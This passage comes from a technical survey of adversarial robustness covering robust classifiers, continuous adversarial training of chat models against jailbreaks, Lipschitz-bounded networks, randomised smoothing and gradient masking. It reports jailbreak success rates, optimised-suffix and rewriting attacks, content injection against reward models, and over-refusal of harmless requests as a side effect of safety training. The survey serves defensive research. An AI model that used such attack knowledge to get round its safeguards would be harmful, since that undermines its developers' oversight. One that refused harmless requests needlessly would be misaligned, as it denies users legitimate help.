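|---|---|---|---|---|
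| CIFAR-10, 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in ℓ2 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 in ℓ∞ | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.52 |

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary ImageNet models has been shrinking. The mean for robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved only from 87.54% to 91.00%.

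Researchers disagree about whether the remaining loss is unavoidable, but for some data it is. In the earlier example, the first measurement averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Suppose an attacker can change each by up to 0.15. The most accurate rule on clean inputs uses both measurements and is almost never wrong, but under attack it is right only about 5% of the time. A rule that uses only the first measurement is right 97.7% of the time on clean inputs and 95.5% under attack. Relying on the second measurement therefore raises clean accuracy but reduces robustness. *VanillaBench* cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that likewise found that the trade-off is inherent.

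Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. Near the true boundary between classes, the usual objective trains a model to keep the original label even if the perturbation has changed the correct one. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks during training can also produce invalid images, so some of the lost accuracy may come from training on wrong labels.

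Experiments give mixed results on whether training on perturbed inputs lowers accuracy on clean ones. *RobustART* (2021) reports that training with a tiny perturbation budget of 0.5/255 raised the clean accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks. For robots, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that ordinary training still gave the most accurate models, although larger networks lost less accuracy, and suggested that even larger transformers might close the gap. In *VanillaBench*, only two of 184 robust models beat the ordinarily trained model of the same architecture, both by about 0.4 points. One was an ImageNet model whose comparison figure came from an older training recipe, which may explain its lead.

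Training on perturbed inputs can also lower clean accuracy without improving robustness. Many researchers train with an objective called TRADES, which adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to β times a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed copies. When Wu and colleagues raised β from 3 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

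People recognise photographs accurately and fairly robustly, so the loss of clean accuracy in today's robust networks probably comes more from the methods and the data than from a fundamental limit. For now, anyone who deploys such a network can expect to lose several percentage points.

### Robust classifiers and human judgement

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the training images, but not necessarily to where people would draw it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers. They searched the latent space of an image generator for pictures that two classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes.

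Each of the four classifiers matched a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50% because people always chose between the answers of two classifiers that disagreed. The narrow range does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest.

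A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be hard, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary photographs, but a person searching a generator's latent space isn't limited to those.

### Robust image encoders

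A vision-language model usually takes its image vectors from a separate encoder, often CLIP's. Developers can therefore make the encoder robust and leave the rest of the model alone. One common approach starts with a copy of the original encoder φ₀ and trains the copy φ to minimise

max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖² over all δ within the budget.

The new encoder should give a perturbed picture the same vector that the old encoder gave the clean one. This training needs no labels, and the language model can use the new encoder without retraining because the vectors for clean pictures stay close to the old ones. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) cites several projects that fine-tune CLIP's image encoder in this general way, including Robust CLIP and Sim-CLIP. It also cites an argument for making the text encoder robust too.

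The approach resembles the defence Xu and colleagues used for their robot model, which still failed most tasks when an optimised patch was in view. A robust encoder also protects only the image input. It does not stop a harmful request made in text or written legibly in the image, because neither relies on fooling the encoder.

### Continuous adversarial training for language models

For a language model, the inner maximum is harder to find because an attacker typing a prompt can only swap whole tokens. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model on attack prompts found by searching through tokens, but this search is slow. Continuous adversarial training perturbs the embeddings instead, so it can use PGD.

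Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the objective from earlier work by Xhonneux and colleagues. Each safety example has a harmful request x, a harmful reply y and a safe reply ỹ. Let e(x) be the embeddings of the request. The first step finds the perturbation δ* that makes the harmful reply most likely, moving each token's embedding by at most ε. The second step changes the weights to minimise

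−α · average of log [ p(ỹ | e(x) + δ*) / p(y | e(x) + δ*) ] − average of log p(reply | request).

The fraction is the probability of the safe reply divided by that of the harmful reply, both under the worst perturbation. If the harmful reply is 100 times as likely, the logarithm is −4.6 and the term adds 4.6α to the loss. If training reverses the ratio, the term subtracts 4.6α. The last term covers ordinary requests with good replies, to keep the model useful. The weight α sets the balance between safety and usefulness. Because the logarithm has no upper limit, training could keep making harmful replies less likely long after they were negligible, so Fu and Wang cut the loss off at a threshold.

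Training took Fu and Wang about 13 to 17 minutes for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with a method that updates only a small number of added weights.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, a method that changes how the training loss is averaged across examples. WARDEN minimises the loss under whichever weights make it highest, within a set distance of the original weights. This gives more weight to harmful requests on which the model still fails.

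Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper inside the model. If h(x) is the vector at some inner layer, the attack searches for a δ that makes the harmful reply likely given h(x) + δ, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. Each attack step takes less compute because it only runs the layers after the perturbed one. The attack can also act more directly on what the model has computed about the request. For example, it could weaken the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found, without anyone having to find a prompt that does so.

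Mishra and colleagues showed that most inner states don't correspond exactly to any prompt. Training may therefore put effort into states that no text comes near, and make the model somewhat less useful in the process. This effort isn't wasted for a model with public weights, because an attacker who runs the model can also change its inner layers.

### Why would perturbed embeddings protect against text?

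The perturbations in continuous training are tiny. Fu and Wang allow each embedding to move by 0.05. Saglam and Kalogerias' steps for Llama 3.1 were about twice as long, and every embedding still decoded to its original token. The training region around a prompt therefore almost certainly contains no other prompt, including any attack prompt. If the training protects against attacks in text, its effect must extend well beyond that region.

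Fu and Wang prove a result for a much simpler system, a linear transformer that performs linear regression. A linear transformer leaves out the nonlinear parts of a real one. The prompt contains N example points with their correct values, and the model predicts the value of a new point. An embedding matrix W first transforms each point. Training perturbs the transformed points by up to ε. The test attack instead perturbs the last M original points by up to ρ, which stands in for an attacker who adds text to the end of a prompt.

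The proof uses the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the embedding matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. Up to constants, the error under attack is at most

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴), plus a constant.

A larger ε in training increases the denominator and so lowers the bound, which links perturbing embeddings to resisting changes to the input. Informally, a change of length ρ to an input point moves its embedding by at most σ_max · ρ, so resistance to perturbations in embedding space carries over to the input if the matrix doesn't stretch inputs too much.

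Uneven singular values make the bound worse. With two singular values and ε = 0.5, the fraction is 2/1.0625, or about 1.9, if both values are 1. If they are 2 and 0.5, it is 16.06/0.125, or about 128. Fu and Wang therefore add a term to the training loss that penalizes the spread of the singular values, and call the resulting method ER-CAT.

The proof covers only linear transformers, which are simpler than the transformers in real language models. Even for linear transformers, it analyses a simplified training problem that bounds the original one. It gives only an upper limit on the error, and lowering that limit doesn't prove that the actual error falls. The test attack makes continuous changes to the points, whereas swapping one token for another in a language model is a large jump.

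### Results on six models

Fu and Wang tested both kinds of training on six chat models, using 100 harmful requests and six attack methods. Four of the methods add an optimised string to the request and two rewrite it. The table gives the average success rate over the six attacks, calculated from their results, and a usefulness score. This score is how often another language model preferred the answers to those of an older OpenAI model, so 50% means equal quality.

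| Model | Attack success: original | Continuous training | ER-CAT | Usefulness: original | Continuous training | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
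| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Training on perturbed embeddings protected every model even against attacks it had not seen in training, but it severely reduced usefulness. Mistral went from clearly better than the older model to much worse.

The case for the extra penalty is weaker. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT balances safety and usefulness better, and for Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen it arguably does. For Llama 3.1 it was worse on both measures, and for Gemma it made almost no difference. Fu and Wang also set the safety weight α to 0.5 for ordinary continuous training but 0.1 for ER-CAT, and the lower α could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful. When they varied the penalty's strength fivefold on two models, the results changed little and in no clear direction. A run with α at 0.1 and no penalty would show how much the singular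 values matter.

### Does the boundary move everywhere?

The training objective covers only perturbations within the budget, measured in the chosen norm. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74 if it is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, but not a change of 0.5 to a single value, which has an ℓ2 length of only 0.5. A network can therefore be robust in one norm and fragile in another.

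The training objective places no requirement on the model's outputs for perturbations even slightly larger than the budget. Training with a larger budget extends the protection to larger perturbations, but more of the perturbed images then stop matching their labels, so the protection cannot be extended indefinitely this way.

Attacks on text differ from one another more than perturbations under different norms do. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that score text, such as the reward models used to train chatbots. Training on PGD perturbations or token swaps made the models harder to fool with word swaps, but it didn't reliably help against content injection, in which the attacker inserts extra text. For reward models, training on injected content protected against word swaps better than PGD training did, so the choice of training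 attack can matter more than its strength.

A chatbot also generates its reply token by token, and training may protect only the beginning. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests. Those tests don't show whether the model would correct itself after starting an unsafe reply, so adversarial training can leave that ability untrained.

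Over-refusal is the same boundary problem in reverse, with the model treating harmless requests as harmful. Continuous adversarial training perturbs harmful requests but not ordinary ones, so its objective pushes the learned boundary away from harmful requests and does little to stop it from moving over harmless ones. Fu and Wang's usefulness scores may partly reflect over-refusal, but they don't separate needless refusals from poor answers.

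Geometry alone doesn't force the model to over-refuse. A boundary can stay ε away from both a harmful and a harmless prompt if the two are at least 2ε apart, and with ε at 0.05 per token, different prompts almost certainly are. But protection against text attacks depends on training changing the model's behavior at distances far greater than ε from the training prompts, and those wider changes can also make it refuse harmless prompts. A developer who wants the protection without the extra refusals has to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in the training, as López-Ávila and colleagues did with their matched pairs.

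## Can a network be built so that its output cannot change quickly?

Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training examples, but nobody can say for certain how far away it ends up. A designer can get a guarantee by limiting how fast the network's output changes anywhere. If F is the network and L its Lipschitz constant, then for any two inputs x and x′

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

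A small L makes a classifier's confident verdicts harder to flip, but in a generator it places different outputs, including safe and unsafe ones, close together. Both effects follow from the same inequality, combined with different facts. A classifier's scores must change a lot before a confident verdict flips, so if they change slowly, the input has to move a long way. In a generator, latent vectors of different classes lie close together, so the images are also close together if the output changes slowly.

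### From a limit on the slope to a certified radius

Let y be the class with the highest score and j any rival. A perturbation δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖ in the ℓ2 norm. The gap between the two scores shrinks fastest when this whole movement goes into lowering y's score and raising j's by the same amount. Each score then changes by L‖δ‖/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2 · L‖δ‖. The verdict can't change while this is less than the margin M, which gives

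certified radius = M / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that computing this radius takes only one run of the network. Finding L is harder. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the radius is 0.71. If twelve layers can each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5, the product is 130, and using it as L gives a radius of only 0.005.

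The product of the layers' constants often greatly overestimates the constant of the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For twelve such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1, but the product is about 17 million.

A large margin doesn't help if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula means a margin of only 0.34.

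Suppose a smooth classifier splits a smooth generator's images into two equally likely classes. At least half of all latent vectors then lie within 0.67 units of the other class, so their images lie within 0.67 · L_g of it, where L_g is the generator's constant. The classifier's margin falls by at most √2 · L_f per unit of image distance, where L_f is the classifier's constant, so the margin on these images is at most 0.95 · L_f · L_g. Lowering L_f makes the classifier less confident about these images without moving them further apart.

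### How to build layers that do not stretch

The usual approach is to build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so that the product of the constants is also at most 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the most W can stretch any vector. Orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect, have singular values of exactly 1. They preserve the size of any change, so the product bound stays close to the network's actual constant.

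Ordinary training steps would soon make W stretch some vectors. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to prevent this:

- Add a penalty to the loss that grows as WᵀW moves away from the identity matrix. This is simple, but W ends up only nearly orthogonal, so it gives no strict guarantee.
- Train a free matrix θ and compute W from it with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix. One formula is W = exp(θ − θᵀ). For a 2 by 2 matrix, this is a rotation whose angle depends on θ, and training can change the angle but can't make W stretch anything.
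- Start with an orthogonal W and move it only along the surface formed by all orthogonal matrices.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the last method in *LipNeXt*, an image classifier with up to two billion parameters. Each step along the surface requires a matrix exponential, which is slow to compute. Training steps in large networks are small, so a few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough, and a correction once per pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

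Hu and colleagues also had to replace the usual convolution layers, which combine each pixel with its neighbours. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

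Such a network can still have margins so small that its certificates, though valid, are useless. Training therefore uses a loss that penalizes margins below √2 · ε, where ε is the radius the designer wants to certify. More training data also helps, and Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raises certified accuracy by about 5%.

Limiting a network to L = 1 does not by itself rule out any boundary that a Lipschitz network with a larger L could represent, because scaling all the scores by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary. Brau and colleagues report proofs that some of these designs can approximate any single-output function with L = 1, but they know of no such proof for functions with several outputs.

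### What the best networks can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The table gives Hu and colleagues' best results next to the best ordinary accuracies in *VanillaBench*. All radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Test | Best ordinary network | LipNeXt, unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
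|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.50% | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.08% | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | 91.00% | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

The ordinary networks may also have had more or better training data, so the guarantee may not account for the whole difference. LipNeXt's training data included generated images for the two CIFAR tests but not for ImageNet.

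These radii are small. Within a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one brightness value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 levels each. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It labelled 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and certified 22.4%.

Networks without guarantees withstand known attacks on far more images than certified networks can guarantee. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in *VanillaBench* withstood attacks of length 0.5 on 87.28% of images, while LipNeXt certified 55.8% of images against attacks of length up to 108/255, or about 0.42. Nobody knows how much of this difference arises because certified networks are weaker and how much because the proofs understate their robustness.

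Networks with L = 1 used to improve little as they grew, but LipNeXt kept improving. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making its layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

A certificate also holds only for the norm used to compute it. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) describes BRONet, which certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Under an ℓ∞ attack with the usual budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 21.0%. A perturbation within that budget can reach an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about twelve times the certified radius. Networks designed for ℓ∞ certified about 35% of images at 8/255, but they labelled only about half of unaltered images correctly.

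The program that computes the certificate can also be wrong. Many programs estimate a matrix's largest singular value with a method that approaches it from below. The errors multiply, so if each of twelve estimates is 2% too low, the certified radius is 27% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits as robust within a distance of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

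### Certifying by vote

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without restricting the network's design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, and answer with the class that the classifier chooses most often. To certify an answer, they

1. use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class;
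2. classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class;
3. compute from the count a lower limit p on the class's true share of the votes, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true share is lower;
4. certify the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p) if p is above ½, and otherwise give no answer.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

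The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. The winning class loses votes fastest if all the copies that voted against it lie beyond a flat plane at right angles to δ. Since a share p of the original cloud lies on the near side, the plane is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. The class keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches that plane. This is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for every classifier. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone, because the classifier's boundary might be that plane.

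The vote makes the output change slowly. Brau and colleagues note that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, however steep the original classifier is. If the original classifier also has a known Lipschitz constant, the certificate can improve. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) finds that using this constant brings certified accuracy closer to accuracy under attack.

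The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a 224 by 224 image and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 194, while the certified radius is 1.16. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on noisy images. More noise gave larger certified radii but lower accuracy.

| Certified radius on ImageNet | σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
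|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, the 37% from 2019 is still well above LipNeXt's 22.4%. But it was measured on only 500 test images, and each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while an uncertified vote among 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The number of copies also limits the radius, which is only about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 get the same class.

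The guarantee is weak against an attacker who can change every pixel slightly. A radius of 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, covers only about 0.8/255 per value, a fifth of the 4/255 limit common for ImageNet. Reaching 4/255 with p = 0.99 would need a σ of about 2.6, more than twice the brightness range. Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) cites work that obtained state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates by converting ℓ2 ones.

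### The law of robustness

Do smooth networks have to be larger? Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that they do if they also have to fit noisy training data closely. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of parameters in the network. Let s² be the noise level, meaning the part of the labels' variance that the inputs can't explain. If the network's mean squared error on the training data is below s² by an amount g, then with high probability

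L ≥ (g/s) · √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but keeping L constant as well takes about nd.

For example, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each gives nd = 47 million. If we ignore the constants and g/s, a network with 60,000 parameters must have an L of at least 28. With 4.7 million parameters the minimum is 3.2, and with 47 million it is 1.

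The proof uses concentration of measure, as the theorem about smooth generators does. In high dimensions, a slowly changing function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it can't be near +1 on a large fraction of inputs and near −1 on another large fraction. If n labels of +1 and −1 are assigned at random, the chance that a fixed function with constant L fits them all is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

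Bubeck and Sellke show that the law is nearly the best possible by constructing a smooth function that fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters. The function has a small bump of the right height at each training point, which works because random points in high dimensions lie far apart.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise. Otherwise a small, smooth function might fit them perfectly.
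- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any slowly changing function of them stays close to its average with high probability, or they come from a mixture of such distributions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to further kinds of data, including examples that depend on one another, and to networks with several outputs.
- Small changes to the parameters make only limited changes to the function, and the parameters are not extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail without the size limit for networks of three or more layers. They left the case of two layers open, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) takes it up.

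The law sets a minimum size, but a network of that size may still not be robust. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke mention this as a way around it. L is only the slope at the steepest point in the input space. They note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is extremely small, so the law doesn't show that typical inputs lie in steep places.

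Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to real images, though they call this application highly speculative. Since images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, they replaced d with a much smaller effective dimension. They estimated that a robust ImageNet classifier needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust networks at the time had at most about a billion, and LipNeXt's two billion is still below the estimated range. Size alone is unlikely to be enough, though, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that a smaller network trained on more images could be more robust than a larger one.

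### Why attention has no such limit

Most language models are transformers, and their attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens. The weights depend on the dot products between tokens, so a change to the input alters both the vectors and their weights.

Take three tokens represented by single numbers: x, a and −a. Suppose that each token's weight is proportional to e raised to its product with x, and that the layer averages the numbers themselves. At x = 0 all three weights are equal and the average is 0. If x increases slightly, the weight of a rises and the weight of −a falls, and the average grows at a rate of

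(2a² + 1) / 3.

For a = 1 the rate is 1, for a = 10 it is 67, and for a = 100 it is 6,667. Since a can be as large as we like, no single L works for all inputs.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a fixed range, but the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors. A text of limited length uses vectors from a finite vocabulary, so a bound always exists for real text, though it may be too large to certify anything.

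*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. In the toy example with a = 10, the distant tokens then get almost no weight, and the rate falls from 67 to about 1. This version has a global Lipschitz constant if the layer uses one matrix for both sides of the comparison instead of the usual two, but the bound on that constant grows as the text gets longer.

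In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights of whole language models throughout training and modified attention so that it had a bound too. A model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to relax the limits until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴, which would make any certified radius meaningless.

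That bound is probably a poor guide to how the model behaves on real text. On one batch of text, the model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from the worst case, but a certificate still has to cover it.

Image transformers have done somewhat better without attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) replaces it with shifts and certifies 34.1% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 9.1% for an earlier certified vision transformer and 35.5% for a convolutional network. LipNeXt makes the same replacement. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

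### Distance is not meaning

A certificate could make a picture filter harder to fool. If the filter passes a picture and certifies that verdict within radius r, it would also pass every picture within r. The picture therefore can't be a copy of a blocked picture altered by r or less, and the filter can check this without seeing the original. However, a stable verdict may still be wrong, as with the digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues fooled within its proven radius.

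The problem is worse for text. Suppose a chatbot has a certificate that its decision to refuse a request will not change within some distance in embedding space. If the distance is too short to reach another token, the certificate covers no other text. If it is long enough to reach other tokens, it may cover words that change a harmful request into a harmless one, and the chatbot would have to refuse both.

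Brau and colleagues describe a method that certifies text classifiers against a given number of edits instead of a distance between vectors. Edits at least correspond to changes a person can type, but counting them doesn't solve this problem, because a single edit can reverse a sentence's meaning by deleting the word "not".

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, argue that no single distance between sentences can suit every task. Replacing "I am happy" with "I am sad" leaves the grammar unchanged but reverses the sentiment. They therefore measure distance inside the model and ask how much its loss changes between nearby points. For two examples, they compute

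difference in loss / distance between their vectors at a chosen layer.

If the losses on two examples differ by 2, the ratio of that difference to the distance between their vectors at a given layer is 4 when the vectors are 0.5 apart and 0.2 when they are 10 apart. A model is knowledge continuous at that layer if the average ratio over pairs of examples from the data is below a chosen limit. This definition requires no distance between texts and no global constant, so it applies to ordinary transformers. Sun and colleagues use it to derive an upper limit on the probability that an example close to a reference group in that layer has a very different loss.

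The guarantee is an average over the data, so unusual examples hardly affect it. Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage for text, but an attacker looks for those examples. The model also learns the distance measure. If it gives a disguised harmful request nearly the same vector as a harmless one, the two count as close, however different their meanings are to people. The loss would reflect the difference only if someone had labelled the disguised request as harmful.

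## Do discrete codes, input cleaning or other designs remove the problem?

Lipschitz layers and smoothing limit how fast the output can change across the input space. A designer can also change the space itself, for example by rounding every input to a coarse grid so that most tiny changes disappear before they reach the network.

### Rounding the input

Rounding an input can absorb a small change or magnify it. Suppose brightness values between 0 and 1 are rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.2. A value of 0.42 becomes 0.4, and it still does after any change of up to 0.031, the usual limit of 8/255. A value of 0.49 also becomes 0.4, but adding 0.02 takes it to 0.51, which rounds to 0.6, so rounding magnifies the change tenfold. A designer can move the thresholds between levels or use fewer of them, but any grid with at least two levels has a threshold somewhere.

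In an image with thousands of values, the two effects roughly cancel. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an attacker wants to raise them all. About 16% of them lie within 0.031 below an edge, and each of these jumps by 0.2, so the average rise is 0.16 × 0.2, or about 0.031, the same as without rounding. Rounding therefore makes the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.02 no safer. An attacker could shift its score by 1.93 without rounding, and with rounding the shift is still 1.93 on average, give or take about 0.08. The attacker also only has to change about a sixth of the values.

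Rounding works better when values lie far from the boundaries of their cells. Handwritten digits are almost pure black and white, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 removes any change of up to 0.3 from pixels darker than 0.2 or brighter than 0.8. Photographs have many intermediate values. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) develops a theory of such defences and concludes that they are unlikely to protect CIFAR-10. Wider cells can remove larger changes, but natural images with different labels can then round to the same image, which reduces accuracy.

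Thermometer codes are a more elaborate kind of rounding. Each brightness value becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every level it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 and 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The network can give each digit its own weight, so its response to brightness need not be linear. The designers wanted to reduce the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But a small change can still move a value across a level, so the argument against ordinary rounding applies here too.

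### Codebooks and text

In a vector-quantised model, an encoder turns each patch of an image into a vector, and the model rounds that vector to the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Suppose the codebook has only two entries, (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the patch's vector is (1, 1). The border between the two entries' regions is the line x₁ = 2, so the vector can move by just under 1 in any direction and still be rounded to (0, 0).

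If the encoder can stretch a change by a factor of 20, a pixel change of length 0.05 can become a change of length 1 in the encoder's output, which may be enough to switch the code. The codebook protects later layers from small changes in that output, but it doesn't make the encoder less sensitive to the pixels. If 1% of patches lie close enough to a border between codes for the attacker's budget to switch them, and patches are independent, about 92% of images with 256 patches have at least one such patch. Whether switching two or three codes changes the verdict depends on the rest of the network.

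A text-only interface is the strictest discretisation in common use. It rules out changes smaller than a token but still allows changes of wording, which were enough to get flagged replies in Saglam and Kalogerias' tests.

### What does an attacker lose without a gradient?

A rounded value stays constant while its input moves within a cell and jumps when the input crosses the edge. Backpropagation through the rounding step therefore returns zero, so the attacker has to try changes and watch the output. Measuring the slope along each of 3,072 brightness values takes about 3,072 queries, while an attacker who has the gradient needs one backward pass. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 128,000 has about 2.56 million possible single-token swaps.

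Slowing the attacker's search helps a service that can limit queries or block suspicious accounts. It helps less than one would expect from the numbers, at least for images, because NIST reports that recent attacks using only the predicted label typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. It also doesn't change the boundary, so if a harmful input close to a harmless one can get through, it still will once the attacker finds it.

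This is gradient masking, and it has misled many researchers about their own defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from one leading conference. The original papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access but did not prove it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. Of these seven, attacks adapted to each defence broke six completely and one partially, within the original papers' budgets.

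| Defence, without adversarial training | Test images | Accuracy its designers reported under attack | Accuracy under adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer codes | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Compression, patch replacement and similar transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Randomly switching off activations | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
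| PixelDefend (input cleaning) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (input cleaning) | Handwritten digits | – | 55% |

The seventh was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its designers had not meant as a defence. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their robustness below what the papers proposing them had claimed.

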